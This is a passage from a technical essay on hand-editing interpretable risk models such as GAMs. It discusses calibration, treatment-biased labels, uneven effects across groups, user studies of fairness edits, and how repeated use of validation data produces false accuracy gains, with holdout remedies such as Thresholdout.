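Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. A calibration plot compares predicted risks with how often the outcome occurred. Of these four, GAM Changer's panel includes only the AUC.

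Of the missing three, calibration in the edited region would probably help an editor most, because it responds to every change in predicted risk, including changes that cross no threshold. For the patients over 100, the editor could compare the average predicted risk before and after the edit with the share who died. The comparison would still be rough with 28 patients, but it would use all of them rather than only the two who crossed the threshold.

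### Labels shaped by past treatment

All these measures, including net benefit, score predictions against the recorded outcomes. If earlier treatment influenced those outcomes, a correct edit can make every measure worse.

In a hypothetical group of 100 asthmatic patients with pneumonia, 5 died after early treatment and 15 would have died without it. The original model predicts a risk of 5% and the edited model predicts 12%. Compared with the recorded deaths, the original model is exactly right and the edited model predicts 7 too many. But the decision about who needs early treatment depends on the risk without it. Compared with those 15 deaths, the edit reduces the error from 10 to 3. The validation data contain only the recorded deaths, so loading more patients from the same records would only give a more precise estimate of the risk with early treatment.

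The sepsis model has a related problem because its labels record treatment rather than illness. A child whose sepsis the doctors missed is labeled as not having it. If an edit raises that child's score above the threshold, the tool shows a new false alarm. If late treatment did cause the dip at 103–104°F, the panel would count some of the children the edit helped most as errors.

The problem can continue after release, because the model then influences treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. It uses a survival model to reserve the treatment for patients predicted to live longest, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have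 benefited lose the treatment and die sooner. The model predicted these early deaths, so its AUC stays high or rises.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose doctors start giving a previously unused treatment to the patients with the highest predicted risk. If it works, fewer of those patients die, the gap in death rates between high-risk and low-risk patients narrows, and the AUC falls because using the model's predictions helped patients.

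van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these results for a very simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Their simulations found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 after release. Real hospitals are messier, but the basic point carries over. Nobody can tell whether a change in AUC is good news without knowing who received treatment before and after.

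Validation data collected after a good edit could lead a later editor to undo it. Suppose an editor raises the risk scores of patients over the age of 100, so a hospital admits more of them and some survive as a result. If the hospital later loads these patients as new validation data, the survivors will look like false alarms, and the next editor may lower the scores again.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This makes sense for a whole model, but an edit that affects one patient in 180, like the one for patients over 100, would need a very large trial of its own. An easier check is to calculate the figures separately for patients who did not receive early treatment, if the records show who they were. Those patients may differ in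 other ways, so the result would be suggestive at best.

An editor who can blame the labels can explain away any bad result. To prevent this, the answers the editor writes before the edit should also state which figures will get worse, in which group and roughly by how much. A fall in accuracy among asthmatic patients would then fit the stated reason for the asthma edit, but a fall among other patients would not.

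### What people do with live figures

Live figures seem to make people check more. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested *Orbit*, a display for models that rank products in an online shop. Twelve practitioners from a large technology company adjusted how much a ranking should favor goals such as clicks, purchases and relevance. Each spent 25 minutes on a task with Orbit and 25 minutes on a similar task in a programming notebook with helper functions. Orbit updated overall metrics, slices and example rankings after every change.

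Participants made an average of 12.4 checks beyond the overall figures and the example in their instructions when using Orbit, compared with 0.6 when using the notebook. They also tried more designs with Orbit (10.8, compared with 3.8). All 12 participants rated the side-by-side view of example rankings as very or extremely important, which supports showing editors the individual cases that an edit changes. But Yang and colleagues did not measure whether the final designs were better, because the right balance between the goals was a matter of judgment. Trying more designs also gives editors more chances to mistake a lucky result for a real improvement.

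In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured the finished models. They recruited 43 people aged 19 to 30 through a university mailing list. Participants predicted high or low income, house prices and heart disease risk using a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no rules. One group could only read the AI's rules. A second wrote and edited rules by hand, with an accuracy figure on screen. A third used a system called CoExplain, which also showed accuracy and could suggest better cut-off values or a different arrangement of the rules.

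The researchers gave the participants and the AI different knowledge. They split the income and heart disease data by sex, and the house data by whether the building was more than 50 years old. They trained the AI on one part of each dataset, here called the original population. They derived a set of rules from the other part, the guideline population, and gave these to participants as background knowledge and a starting point. This imitates a situation where an expert's textbook describes different patients from those in the model's training data.

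| Group | People | Accuracy on the original population | Accuracy on the guideline population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 15 | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| Edited by hand | 14 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Edited with CoExplain's suggestions | 14 | 69.9% | 75.7% |

Participants began with rules for another population and built whole trees, whereas the sepsis team changed a few stretches of an otherwise intact model, so the first column of percentages does not show that hand-editing lowers accuracy by 19 points. The 22-point gain in the last column is also not evidence that human knowledge improves models in general, because the AI was not trained on the guideline population and the participants had rules derived from it. Results on that population varied widely between tasks, and the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

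The on-screen figure most likely showed accuracy on the original population, because Chen and colleagues describe it as accuracy "on the training set" and the AI's training data came from that population. If so, the people who edited by hand could see their accuracy on the original population and still finished far below the unedited model. More rounds of editing made no detectable difference to this result. Participants found it hard to choose cut-off values, and some trusted their own reasoning over the displayed score. They could see from the figure that a rule performed badly, but not how to find a better one.

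If the figure instead covered the guideline population, participants could not see the accuracy they were losing on the other population. Both editing groups had a display, so the study cannot show whether it helped or harmed.

One participant on the income task alternated between hand edits and CoExplain's suggestions. The participant's first rules had a displayed accuracy of 66.02%, which CoExplain's suggestions raised to 71.77%. The participant accepted them and made more changes by hand, and accuracy fell to 68.64%. CoExplain raised it to 71.89%, another round of hand edits lowered it to 71.77%, and a last set of suggestions raised it to 73.77%. The final accuracy corresponded to 1,181 correct predictions, so it was measured on about 1,600 cases. The fall from 71.89% to 71.77% was therefore a net loss of two correct predictions, the same number as in the pneumonia edit. Two decimal places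 make such a difference look more meaningful than it is, and showing the number of changed predictions would be clearer.

Live feedback can also favor the wrong model when its cases come from a different population than the one the model will serve. On the original population, the hand-edited models looked 19 points worse than the unedited one, but a hospital or lender serving people like those in the guideline population would have been better off with the edited models, at least in this sample. A live display should therefore name the population and period its cases come from. If the model will serve different people, the editor needs a second figure calculated on labelled cases from those people.

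## Checking whether an edit harms one group more than another

Performance figures for the right population can still hide an edit's uneven effect on groups within it. An edit to a neutral feature such as job tenure affects a group more if more of its members fall in the edited range.

Suppose a lender lowers the scores of applicants who have spent less than two years in their current job. Out of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 240 women and 120 men fall in that range (all these figures are invented). If the lower score turns an approval into a refusal for a quarter of them, 60 women and 30 men lose a loan. For each group,

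$$\text{share who lose a loan} = \text{share in the edited range} \times \text{share of those who cross the threshold}$$

This gives 24% × 25% = 6% for women and 12% × 25% = 3% for men. The groups can also differ in how many people cross the cut-off. If the range held 120 women and 120 men, but more of the women had scores just above the cut-off, more women would still lose loans.

### Finding out who is in the edited range

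GAM Changer helps with the first part of this calculation. Once the editor selects a stretch of a curve, and before any change, the tool shows how the cases in that stretch differ from everyone else. Wang and colleagues describe the method:

1. Find the loaded cases that fall in the selected stretch.
2. For every other feature, calculate what share of these cases falls in each bin or category.
3. Calculate the same shares for all the training data.
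4. Measure the distance between the two sets of shares.
5. List the features from the largest distance to the smallest, and draw the two distributions over each other.

If a feature is unrelated to the edited one, the selected cases should have similar values for it to the other cases. Related features therefore appear at the top of the list. The edit to patients over 100 mostly affected women, and sex ranked second among the categorical features. In a model of house prices, selecting high-quality houses showed that year of construction was a related feature, so an edit to those houses would mainly affect newer ones.

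If $p_b$ is the share of all cases in category $b$ and $q_b$ is the share of the selected cases, the distance is

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_b (q_b - p_b)^2}$$

In the lending example, women make up 50% of all applicants but 66.7% of the 360 in the edited range, while men make up 50% and 33.3% respectively. The distance is $\sqrt{0.167^2 + 0.167^2}$, or about 0.24.

This number is useful only for ranking attributes, and it can rank them badly because squaring the differences makes a shift look smaller when it is spread over many categories. Suppose 10% of applicants come from each of ten regions. In the edited range, five regions supply 17% of the applicants each and the other five supply 3% each. The distance is $\sqrt{10 \times 0.07^2}$, or about 0.22, so region ranks below sex. But the edit is nearly six times as likely to apply to someone from the first five regions as to someone from the others,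 whereas it is only twice as likely to apply to a woman as to a man.

Rare groups have a similar problem. If a minority makes up 2% of all applicants and 6% of those in the edited range, its members are three times as common there as among all applicants, yet the distance is only about 0.06. An editor who reads only the top of the list would miss them. Dividing the second share by the first would show the overrepresentation more clearly.

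A feature can also rank high by chance when the range holds few cases. If half of all patients are women, a random group of 28 patients will include at least 20 of one sex about 3.6% of the time. A 20–8 split gives a distance of 0.30, which is larger than the distance in the lending example.

### What the list leaves out

The tool can compare only features that someone has recorded and loaded. The sepsis model's features do not include the child's sex, ethnicity or family income, so the list could not have shown whether flattening the dip at 103–104°F affected some of these groups more than others. A hospital that holds such data elsewhere can link it to the cases and run the comparison separately, without giving the data to the model.

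The list also covers only one feature at a time. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men, and the edited range contains only younger women and older men. Women and younger people each still make up half of the range, so the distances for sex and age are both zero, even though the edit affects only two of the four groups. The tool's slice scope has the same limitation.

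The display also cannot show whether the edit helps or harms the people it affects, so the editor has to check how those people's scores, decisions and errors change.

### How many slices, and how large

Checking more slices raises the chance that at least one will look harmed by accident. People commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in each comparison. At that rate, if the slices don't overlap and the edit harms none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm among $k$ slices is $1 - 0.95^k$.

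| Slices checked | Chance that at least one looks bad by accident |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 50 | 92% |

Real slices overlap, which changes these percentages, but on average one harmless slice in 20 will still raise a false alarm. The number of slices also grows quickly when an editor combines features. The pneumonia model has 27 categorical features. If each had only two values, there would be 54 slices based on a single feature and 1,404 based on a pair. About 70 of those 1,404 slices would raise a false alarm by chance.

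The simplest protection is to name a few slices before making the edit, choosing ones that someone has a reason to worry about. If another slice looks bad later, the editor can check it on new cases before concluding that the edit harmed it. Alternatively, the editor can require stronger evidence of harm for every slice, for instance by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of slices.

The opposite problem is that real harm can go unnoticed in small slices. The next table shows roughly how many labelled cases a slice needs to give the editor an 80% chance of detecting a five-point loss of accuracy, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

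| Comparison | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Same people before and after an edit that spoils 5% of predictions and corrects none | 160 |
| Same people before and after an edit that spoils 10% and corrects 5% | 470 |
| Two different groups, one with 85% accuracy and the other with 80% | 900 in each |

Comparing the same people before and after the edit takes fewer cases because only the predictions that change matter. An edit that corrects some predictions and spoils others takes more, because the two kinds of change partly cancel out. If the editor checks 54 slices and divides the 5% significance level among them, the number of cases needed rises from 470 to about 1,030.

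A group that makes up 2% of the population would supply only 100 of the 5,000 cases that GAM Changer can handle smoothly. To get 470 cases from that group, the editor would need 23,500 in total, more than the whole pneumonia dataset. A five-point loss in accuracy across a slice is also drastic for a local edit. If the edit reaches a tenth of the slice, the errors it adds, minus those it corrects, must equal half of the predictions it reaches.

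An editor can see which decisions an edit changes without knowing the outcomes. A lender could run the old and new models on every application from the past year, including those it refused, and count the changed decisions in each group. This would use far more cases than the labelled validation data. It wouldn't show which changes were mistakes, but if the edit changed approvals to refusals for 6% of women and 3% of men, the lender would know it had a difference to justify.

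### Deleting a feature leaves its relatives in place

An editor who finds that a model uses sex directly might set that feature's contribution to zero. This removes the direct effect, but not the effect of other features that differ between women and men.

Suppose a loan model's feature for sex lowers women's scores by 0.30 relative to men's. The model also subtracts 0.80 for part-time work, which 40% of the women and 10% of the men do. This lowers the average score by 0.32 for women and 0.08 for men, which adds 0.24 to the gap and brings it to 0.54. Deleting the contribution of sex would still leave a gap of 0.24.

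Retraining without the feature may not close the gap either, because the program can rely more on correlated features. If it increased the penalty for part-time work, the gap could end up larger than 0.24.

*D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) measured the gaps between women and men that remained after the sex column was removed before training. Ghai and Mueller trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, using data on 895 women and 2,105 men from the 1994 US census. The model's false positive rate, the share of lower earners it wrongly classed as high earners, still differed by 22.5 percentage points between women and men. Its false negative rate, the share of high earners it missed, differed by 18 points. Without the sex column, the model could treat women and men differently only through other features, such as marital status and working hours.

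After deleting a sensitive feature, an editor should compare the groups' average scores again and find out which curves produce the remaining gap. Some of those curves may be legitimate, so someone has to decide which differences the model may use. For example, part-time workers may really be less able to repay a large loan, and deleting the curve for part-time work too could lead the lender to approve loans that people can't afford.

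### What happens when people edit for fairness

Several experiments have asked people to make that decision. The one closest to manual editing is reported in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2022), which analyzed the work of 388 people, most of them from Europe, who examined a loan model for 20 minutes. Participants didn't need experience of lending or AI. The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Participants could mark any of 300 decisions as fair or unfair and suggest different weights for an application, but the system didn't show how their changes affected the model.

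The model was unfair to foreigners as measured by disparate impact, the acceptance rate for foreigners divided by the rate for citizens. Nakao and colleagues treat a ratio below 0.8 as discriminatory, following a US legal benchmark. The lender's original decisions had a ratio of 0.854 and the model's had a ratio of 0.718, so training had widened the gap.

Of the participants, 230 suggested new weights. Averaging their suggestions raised the ratio to 0.814, just above the benchmark. When the researchers applied each person's weights separately, half of the 230 improved the ratio, to an average of 0.91, and half made it worse, to an average of 0.63.

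The pooled result is also limited because it didn't come from a single model that a bank could use on new customers. The researchers averaged the weights separately for each application and applied them to that same application. A higher ratio also doesn't show whether foreigners gained or citizens lost. If a bank accepts 70% of citizens and 50.3% of foreigners, it can raise the ratio to 0.814 by accepting 57% of foreigners or by cutting the rate for citizens to 61.8%. Participants seem to have focused on citizens, since 58% of their "unfair" marks went to accepted citizens and only 14% to rejected foreigners.

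The people whose edits helped foreigners and those whose edits harmed them differed most clearly in the weights they gave credit risk and type of loan. They did not differ significantly in the weight they gave nationality. This is consistent with the effect of deleting a feature, since much of a group's disadvantage can come from features that don't name the group. An editor who checked only the nationality weight would not have known which edits were harmful.

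*Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies in which participants again judged loan decisions. The program responded by retraining a more complex model, so these were not manual edits. In the first study, 58 people saw no results as they worked. In the second, 66 people saw accuracy and fairness figures update after each response and could undo their last response.

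The table shows the lowest group acceptance rate divided by the highest, so 1 means equal rates. In each study, the researchers reversed the recorded outcome of every decision a participant called unfair, then retrained one model on everyone's responses.

| Groups compared | First study, before and after | Second study, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.85, 0.83 |
| Marital status | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.75 |
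| Age | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.68, 0.63 |

All three ratios improved slightly without live figures, while accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.0%. With live figures, equality improved for marital status but worsened for sex and age. When the researchers also used participants' suggested weights in the second study, the ratio fell to 0.78 for sex and 0.53 for age, and accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.0%.

These results don't show that live fairness figures do harm. The two studies used different training samples and began with different levels of inequality, and neither randomly assigned people to work with or without the figures. The second test set had only 1,000 applications, so some of the smaller changes may be noise. Pooling participants' judgments also affected the outcome. In the second study, participants' own models became fairer by age, on average, on another measure, which compares error rates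 between groups, but the combined model became less fair. Many people had judged the same applications, sometimes in conflicting ways.

Participants also disagreed about what fairness meant. Before the second study, 31 of the 66 chose the view that people should get the same treatment whether or not they belong to a legally protected group. Another 25 chose the view that protected groups should not suffer disproportionately. Only the second view gives an editor a clear reason to raise the ratio on the screen. In the first study, the feature whose weight most people wanted to change was car ownership, which few fairness checks would include. A team should therefore agree on a definition of fairness before it starts editing, because members with different definitions may undo each other's work.

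Ghai and Mueller's tool, D-BIAS, draws a diagram in which arrows show how one feature influences another. The user can weaken or delete an arrow that seems unfair, and the tool then generates an altered dataset for training a new model. In a test on the census data, the researchers deleted the arrows from sex to marital status, type of employer and working hours. In the altered dataset, the share of women recorded as high earners rose from 12% to 21%, while the share of men fell from 31% to about 27%.

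They repeated the exercise with invented hiring data and with COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. The table compares two models, one trained without the sensitive column and one trained on the altered data. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Dataset and groups | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, by sex | 77%, then 77% | 6.8, then 3.6 | 14.3, then 1.4 |
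| Census income, by sex | 82%, then 75% | 22.5, then 1.9 | 18.0, then 2.3 |
| COMPAS, by race | 67%, then 63% | 16.9, then 1.6 | 23.1, then 0.7 |

The gaps in error rates shrank in all three cases. In COMPAS, however, the gap between racial groups in how often they received the favorable outcome fell only from 12.1 to 11.1 points. An editor who checked only one of these measures would call the result a success if it was error rates and a failure if it was outcomes.

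D-BIAS's developers made these edits themselves, so the table shows what the tool can do when experts use it. They also tested it with ten volunteers, eight of them graduate students, but measured the volunteers' opinions rather than the fairness of their results. The volunteers trusted D-BIAS more than an automated alternative but found it harder to use. Unlike GAM Changer, D-BIAS lets users define a group by several attributes at once and compare, say, Black women with white men.

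Work since 2025 gives more evidence that improving fairness usually involves a tradeoff. In *FairPlay* (2025), groups of people jointly altered a dataset in four user studies. A score for unequal treatment of individuals fell from 22.11 to between 0.04 and 3.21, but the models' accuracy also fell. A low score doesn't show that a model is useful, because a model that gave everyone the same answer would also treat similar people alike. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examined eight automatic methods for reducing bias in tabular data. All eight tended to narrow gaps by raising the rate at which the disadvantaged group received the favorable prediction and lowering it for the advantaged group. Hand edits may behave differently, but an editor should report both groups' rates, since the gap alone doesn't show whether one group gained, the other lost, or both.

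Explaining a model's bias may also help the people who use its advice. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested a visual explanation of bias with 48 non-experts who made parole decisions, and reports that it made their decisions fairer. They were deciding individual cases, so the result doesn't show that the same explanation would lead to better edits to a model.

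### Showing editors their own choices

An editor can also introduce bias by overlooking some groups. One proposed remedy is an interaction trace, a display of what the person has looked at so far. In *Left, Right, and Gender*, Wall, Narechania and colleagues (2021) tested whether such a display changes people's decisions.

Participants chose ten of 180 fictitious politicians for a committee to review public opinion on an abortion law in the US state of Georgia. The program colored the politicians they had already examined and compared the mix of those politicians with the mix in the data, for instance by sex and party. Some participants saw this feedback while they worked, some saw a summary before they could revise their choices, some saw both, and a control group saw neither until the end. Everyone also did a similar task with movies.

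The small laboratory studies that preceded the main experiment gave inconsistent results. In one with 24 people, those who saw the trace tended to choose committees whose gender balance was closer to that of the full list. The next, also with 24 people, did not reproduce this tendency. The main experiment, with 50 online participants, found no support for the idea that traces make final choices more representative. If anything, people who saw them chose committees whose party balance was further from that of the full list.

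The study also found some smaller effects. People who saw a summary before revising made more changes to their committees, but not to their movie selections. The control group more often expressed surprise when they saw what they had focused on, which suggests that earlier traces had made the other participants more aware of their focus. Wall and colleagues suspect that this awareness also strengthened deliberate preferences. One participant wanted mostly women on the committee because the law concerned abortion, and a reminder that only 32% of the politicians were women gave that participant no reason to choose fewer.

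With only 11 to 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. But participants who had the live comparison panel interacted with it only once or twice on average during the political task. A newer tool, *SuperProvenanceWidgets* (2026), marks filters that the user has never touched, such as one for sex or region, to help users notice gaps in their attention. The paper illustrates this with an analyst who overlooks some regions, but doesn't measure the tool's effect.

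Traces seem most useful for catching slips. In one of the laboratory studies, a participant who had chosen ten Democrats for a committee looked at the trace and realized she had forgotten to remove a filter. She changed the committee to six Democrats and four Republicans. Someone editing a model could make a similar mistake by checking an edit on men and forgetting to check it on women. A tool could prevent this more reliably than a trace by blocking the save until the editor has opened every slice on a list agreed beforehand.

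## Keeping edits from fitting the validation data

If a tool makes editors open more slices, they will catch more mistakes, but they will also learn more about the validation data from each extra figure. If they use those figures to choose the next edit, they risk what Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) call adaptive overfitting in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which is overfitting caused by reusing test data. In *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) warn that once users can change a model in response to validation results, the validation set is "effectively only another training dataset".

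### How 20 useless edits can raise accuracy

Suppose an editor tries 20 edits that have no real value. Each one changes the model's prediction for 50 of 5,000 validation cases, and each changed prediction is equally likely to become right or wrong. An edit like this does nothing on average, but by chance its effect on accuracy varies, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{50}}{5000} \approx 0.0014$$

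or 0.14 percentage points. The editor keeps an edit only if accuracy rises. About nine of the 20 pass, and each of those corrects about six more predictions than it spoils. Together they add about 56 correct predictions, so the displayed accuracy rises by 1.1 points. The expected gain on new patients is zero.

If an editor tries $k$ useless edits, each changing a share $f$ of the predictions on $n$ validation cases, then

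$$\text{false gain} \approx 0.4 \times k \times \sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

The factor 0.4 is the average of a standard normal distribution with negative values set to zero, since undoing edits that lower the validation score replaces their losses with zero. The table gives the false gain in percentage points when each edit changes 1% of predictions.

| Validation cases | 5 edits tried | 20 edits tried | 50 edits tried |
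|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 8.9 |
| 5,000 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 50,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The calculation assumes that the edits succeed or fail independently, which is roughly true if they affect different patients. Edits that affect the same patients tend to succeed or fail together. An editor who tries 20 slightly different heights for one stretch of a curve therefore has fewer than 20 independent chances of a false gain, and the gains don't add up because only one height can be kept. Some real edits also improve the model, and the screen would then show the real and false gains combined, with no way to tell them apart.

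Measuring accuracy on a narrow scope makes the problem worse. Only 28 of the loaded pneumonia patients were over 100. If an editor tries five adjustments to that part of the age curve that are no better than chance, each changing a different pair of predictions, there is a 76% chance that at least one corrects both predictions in its pair, which would raise accuracy in the selected region by 7 percentage points.

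### When the feedback comes from training cases

The training cases that Wang and colleagues loaded for feedback in both medical examples create a second bias, which works against some good edits.

Suppose two neighboring bins each have 100 training patients and a true risk of 20%. By chance, 26 patients die in one and 14 in the other, so the program fits risks of about 26% and 14%. An editor who sets both to 20% removes only noise. But the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome rises by 0.0036 on the training patients, because the original predictions matched the chance difference in their deaths. On new patients it falls by 0.0036, so an editor who relied on the training figure would undo a change that improved the model.

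One data scientist whom Wang and colleagues interviewed had found that removing small bumps and enforcing monotone curves improved accuracy after deployment. Feedback based on training cases could have hidden that improvement.

Loading separate validation cases removes the bias toward the original curve, but not the false gain from choosing edits by their scores. That gain arises on any set of cases the editor uses repeatedly.

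### What happened when 25 practitioners chose features

*Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) reports the most direct test with people. The 25 participants were researchers and students who had taken a machine learning course or built models. Each worked on a model that classified movie reviews as positive or negative, using about 6,460 words and short phrases as features. Each model had a random 400 reviews for training and another 100 for feedback. The researchers held back the same 2,500 reviews from everyone as a test set.

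Participants saw 56 words or phrases, one at a time, and decided whether the model should keep each one. The screen showed examples of its use and the model's F1 score on the 100 feedback reviews with and without it. F1 combines the share of reviews called positive that really are positive with the share of positive reviews that the model finds. The program retrained the model after each removal, so these were not strictly manual edits, but participants still made a change and then looked at the score, as they would when editing by hand.

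| Reviews | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 used for feedback | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| 2,500 kept for testing | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The participants would have seen a gain of 4 points, but the test set showed a loss of about 1. Wu and colleagues report that the 95% confidence interval for the loss includes zero, and a rank test gave a p-value of 0.23. But the standard deviation they report, 0.019 across 25 participants, would normally give an interval from about −0.019 to −0.003, which suggests a clearer loss. The study gives no evidence of a real improvement, whichever interval is correct.

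The feedback set had only 100 reviews. At an accuracy near 77%, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 4 points in either direction, which is close to the typical difference of 4 or 5 points between the two scores on the screen.

The participants were not simply chasing the score. Wu and colleagues fitted a formula to their decisions:

$$\text{log-odds of keeping a word} = -1.67 + 1.10\,S + 3.27\,P$$

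Here $S$ is the change in F1 from keeping the word and $P$ is the strength of its positive or negative meaning in a dictionary, both on standardized scales. The full formula has a third, negligible term. Prior belief about the word therefore counted about three times as much as the score. An earlier experiment with 100 online workers, who saw invented scores, gave almost the same weights. Afterwards, the practitioners rated the importance of their knowledge of the words at 4.24 out of 5 and that of the score at 1.96.

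On average they removed 28.3 words, and the feedback score had favored removing 14.2 of those. About 13 would have matched by chance if they had ignored the score. But the feedback score rose by 4 points while the test score didn't rise, so their choices must have depended to some extent on the 100 reviews used for feedback. A slight influence repeated over 56 decisions seems to have been enough to cause this difference.

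Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations of users, covering three datasets, three sizes of dataset, three types of model and several ways of changing the features. Some simulated users followed only the score, some only the dictionary, and some the mixture that fitted the practitioners. None of the three rules improved performance on test data on average. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because the users who ignored the score did no better. Removing words because of their general meaning wasn't a good way to improve these models.

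With 500 reviews or messages for training and feedback combined, the simulated edits helped slightly. With 1,000 they made no clear difference, and with 5,000 they did harm on average. This fits the idea that human knowledge is most useful when data are scarce, although models trained on little data were still worse overall, with or without the edits. Of the three model types, logistic regression is the closest to a GAM, since it amounts to a GAM whose curves are all straight lines. Its results varied least from run to run, but it was the only one with a statistically significant average loss.

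A physician editing a temperature curve probably knows more about fever than a student knows about which words help a classifier. The study is therefore weak evidence against edits that rest on a checkable reason, though much better evidence against making a long series of small choices while watching a noisy score.

### Separating what the editor knows from what the screen showed

Data can influence an editor through the shape function, which summarizes the training data, as well as through performance figures on the training or validation data. If an editor strengthens a curve's pattern because it looks convincing, the same evidence influences the model twice.

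Daee and colleagues tried to correct for this double counting. They recruited 48 university students and researchers and analyzed the answers of 45. Participants helped a model predict star ratings for kitchen products from the words in customer reviews, using sliders to give the probability that each of 70 keywords was relevant. Each slider started at zero for 23 people and at the model's estimate from the training data for the other 22.

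The correction assumes that a person combines the displayed estimate with personal knowledge according to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability. If the machine showed probability $p$ and the person answered $q$, the person's own evidence $a$ satisfies

$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}$$

On the log-odds scale, this subtracts what the machine showed from what the person answered. A result of $a = 0.5$ means the person added nothing. For the word "best", the machine showed 0.89 and the average answer was 0.90, which gives $a = 0.53$. For "good", the machine showed 0.26 and the average answer was 0.71, which gives $a = 0.87$. The model therefore changes a lot for "good", where people disagreed with the machine, and barely changes for "best", where they agreed.

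| Version of the model | Mean squared error on 4,649 test reviews |
|---|---|
| No human input | 1.835 |
| Sliders started at zero | 1.749 |
| Sliders started at the machine's estimate | 1.744 |
| Same answers, after the correction | 1.705 |

Human input helped here, unlike in the movie study. The model had only 500 training reviews for 824 keywords, and it used people's answers as evidence rather than as instructions to delete a feature. The correction reduced the error further for all 22 participants, but a typical error fell only from about 1.32 stars to 1.31.

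Ten of the 22 said they hadn't considered the machine's estimates much, yet the correction improved their results too. They may have been influenced without noticing, or the correction may help partly for some other reason, such as toning down extreme answers. The correction also covers only a single round of simple numerical answers, and nobody has shown that it works for someone who reshapes a curve over an hour of editing.

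An easier precaution for GAMs is to ask the expert to sketch the expected curve before seeing the fitted one. Where the two agree, the sketch is independent evidence for the pattern, because the fitted curve couldn't have influenced it.

### Keeping a sealed test set

The standard remedy is to split the data into training, validation and test sets, and to leave the test set unused until the edits are finished. In the movie study, testing on such a set showed that the apparent gain was false.

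A sealed set needs to be large enough to expose a false gain. The roughly nine surviving edits in the 20-edit example change about 440 predictions out of 5,000. With 5,000 sealed cases, the measured change in accuracy would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so the team would probably notice that most of the 1.1-point gain had vanished. With 1,000 sealed cases, the standard deviation would be 0.9 points, and the team could easily mistake the false gain for a real one.

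Dividing the data leaves less of it for training. If the pneumonia team had reserved 30% of its 14,199 patients for a sealed test and another 20% for feedback, the program would have learned from about 7,100 patients instead of 9,900. The feedback set would have contained about 2,840 patients, only around 16 of them over age 100.

If the team goes back to editing after a disappointing result on the sealed set, that result will influence its next choices, so the sealed cases become validation data and can no longer serve as an independent test. The team also can't tell from the result which edits were responsible. It can use patients who arrive later as a new sealed set, but it has to wait for them and for their outcomes. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), a group that includes staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, note in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*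 that large, high-quality test datasets are especially hard to obtain in medicine. This is why researchers have looked for safe ways to reuse test cases.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how badly ordinary reuse of a holdout set can fail. The researchers generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random features and a random yes-or-no label, so no model could be right more than half the time on new cases. They then imitated an analyst who picks features that correlate with the label in both sets and lets them vote. With 500 features, the model scored over 63% on the holdout set. The vote combined the features' slight accidental correlations with the label, just as an editor combines chance improvements by keeping edits that happened to raise the validation score.

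Cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data into different training and validation parts, would not have prevented this, because the analyst would still have used the same cases both to choose the features and to judge the result.

Their remedy places a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can see the training data freely but can only question the holdout set through the program. For an edited model, it would work like this:

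1. The program calculates the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the gap between the two figures with a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, it shows the training figure. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, it shows the holdout figure with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
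5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise keeps any single case from having much influence on any answer, a property called differential privacy. An analyst who can't learn much about individual cases can't fit a model to their chance patterns. In the pure-noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. In a second experiment, Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the features weakly correlated with the label, and the analyst still found a good model.

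The threshold is hard to set for hand-editing. Dwork and colleagues used 4 points in their experiments, so the displayed accuracy could be wrong by that much without triggering a warning. The false gain from 20 useless edits is only 1.1 points, and the repair for patients over 100 changed overall accuracy by 0.04 points. A stricter threshold requires far more data. By the formula in their proof, 20 checks with an error of at most one point, 95% confidence and a budget of one warning would need about 113 million holdout cases. They say they don't intend the proof's settings for direct use. Looser settings worked in their experiments, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover them.

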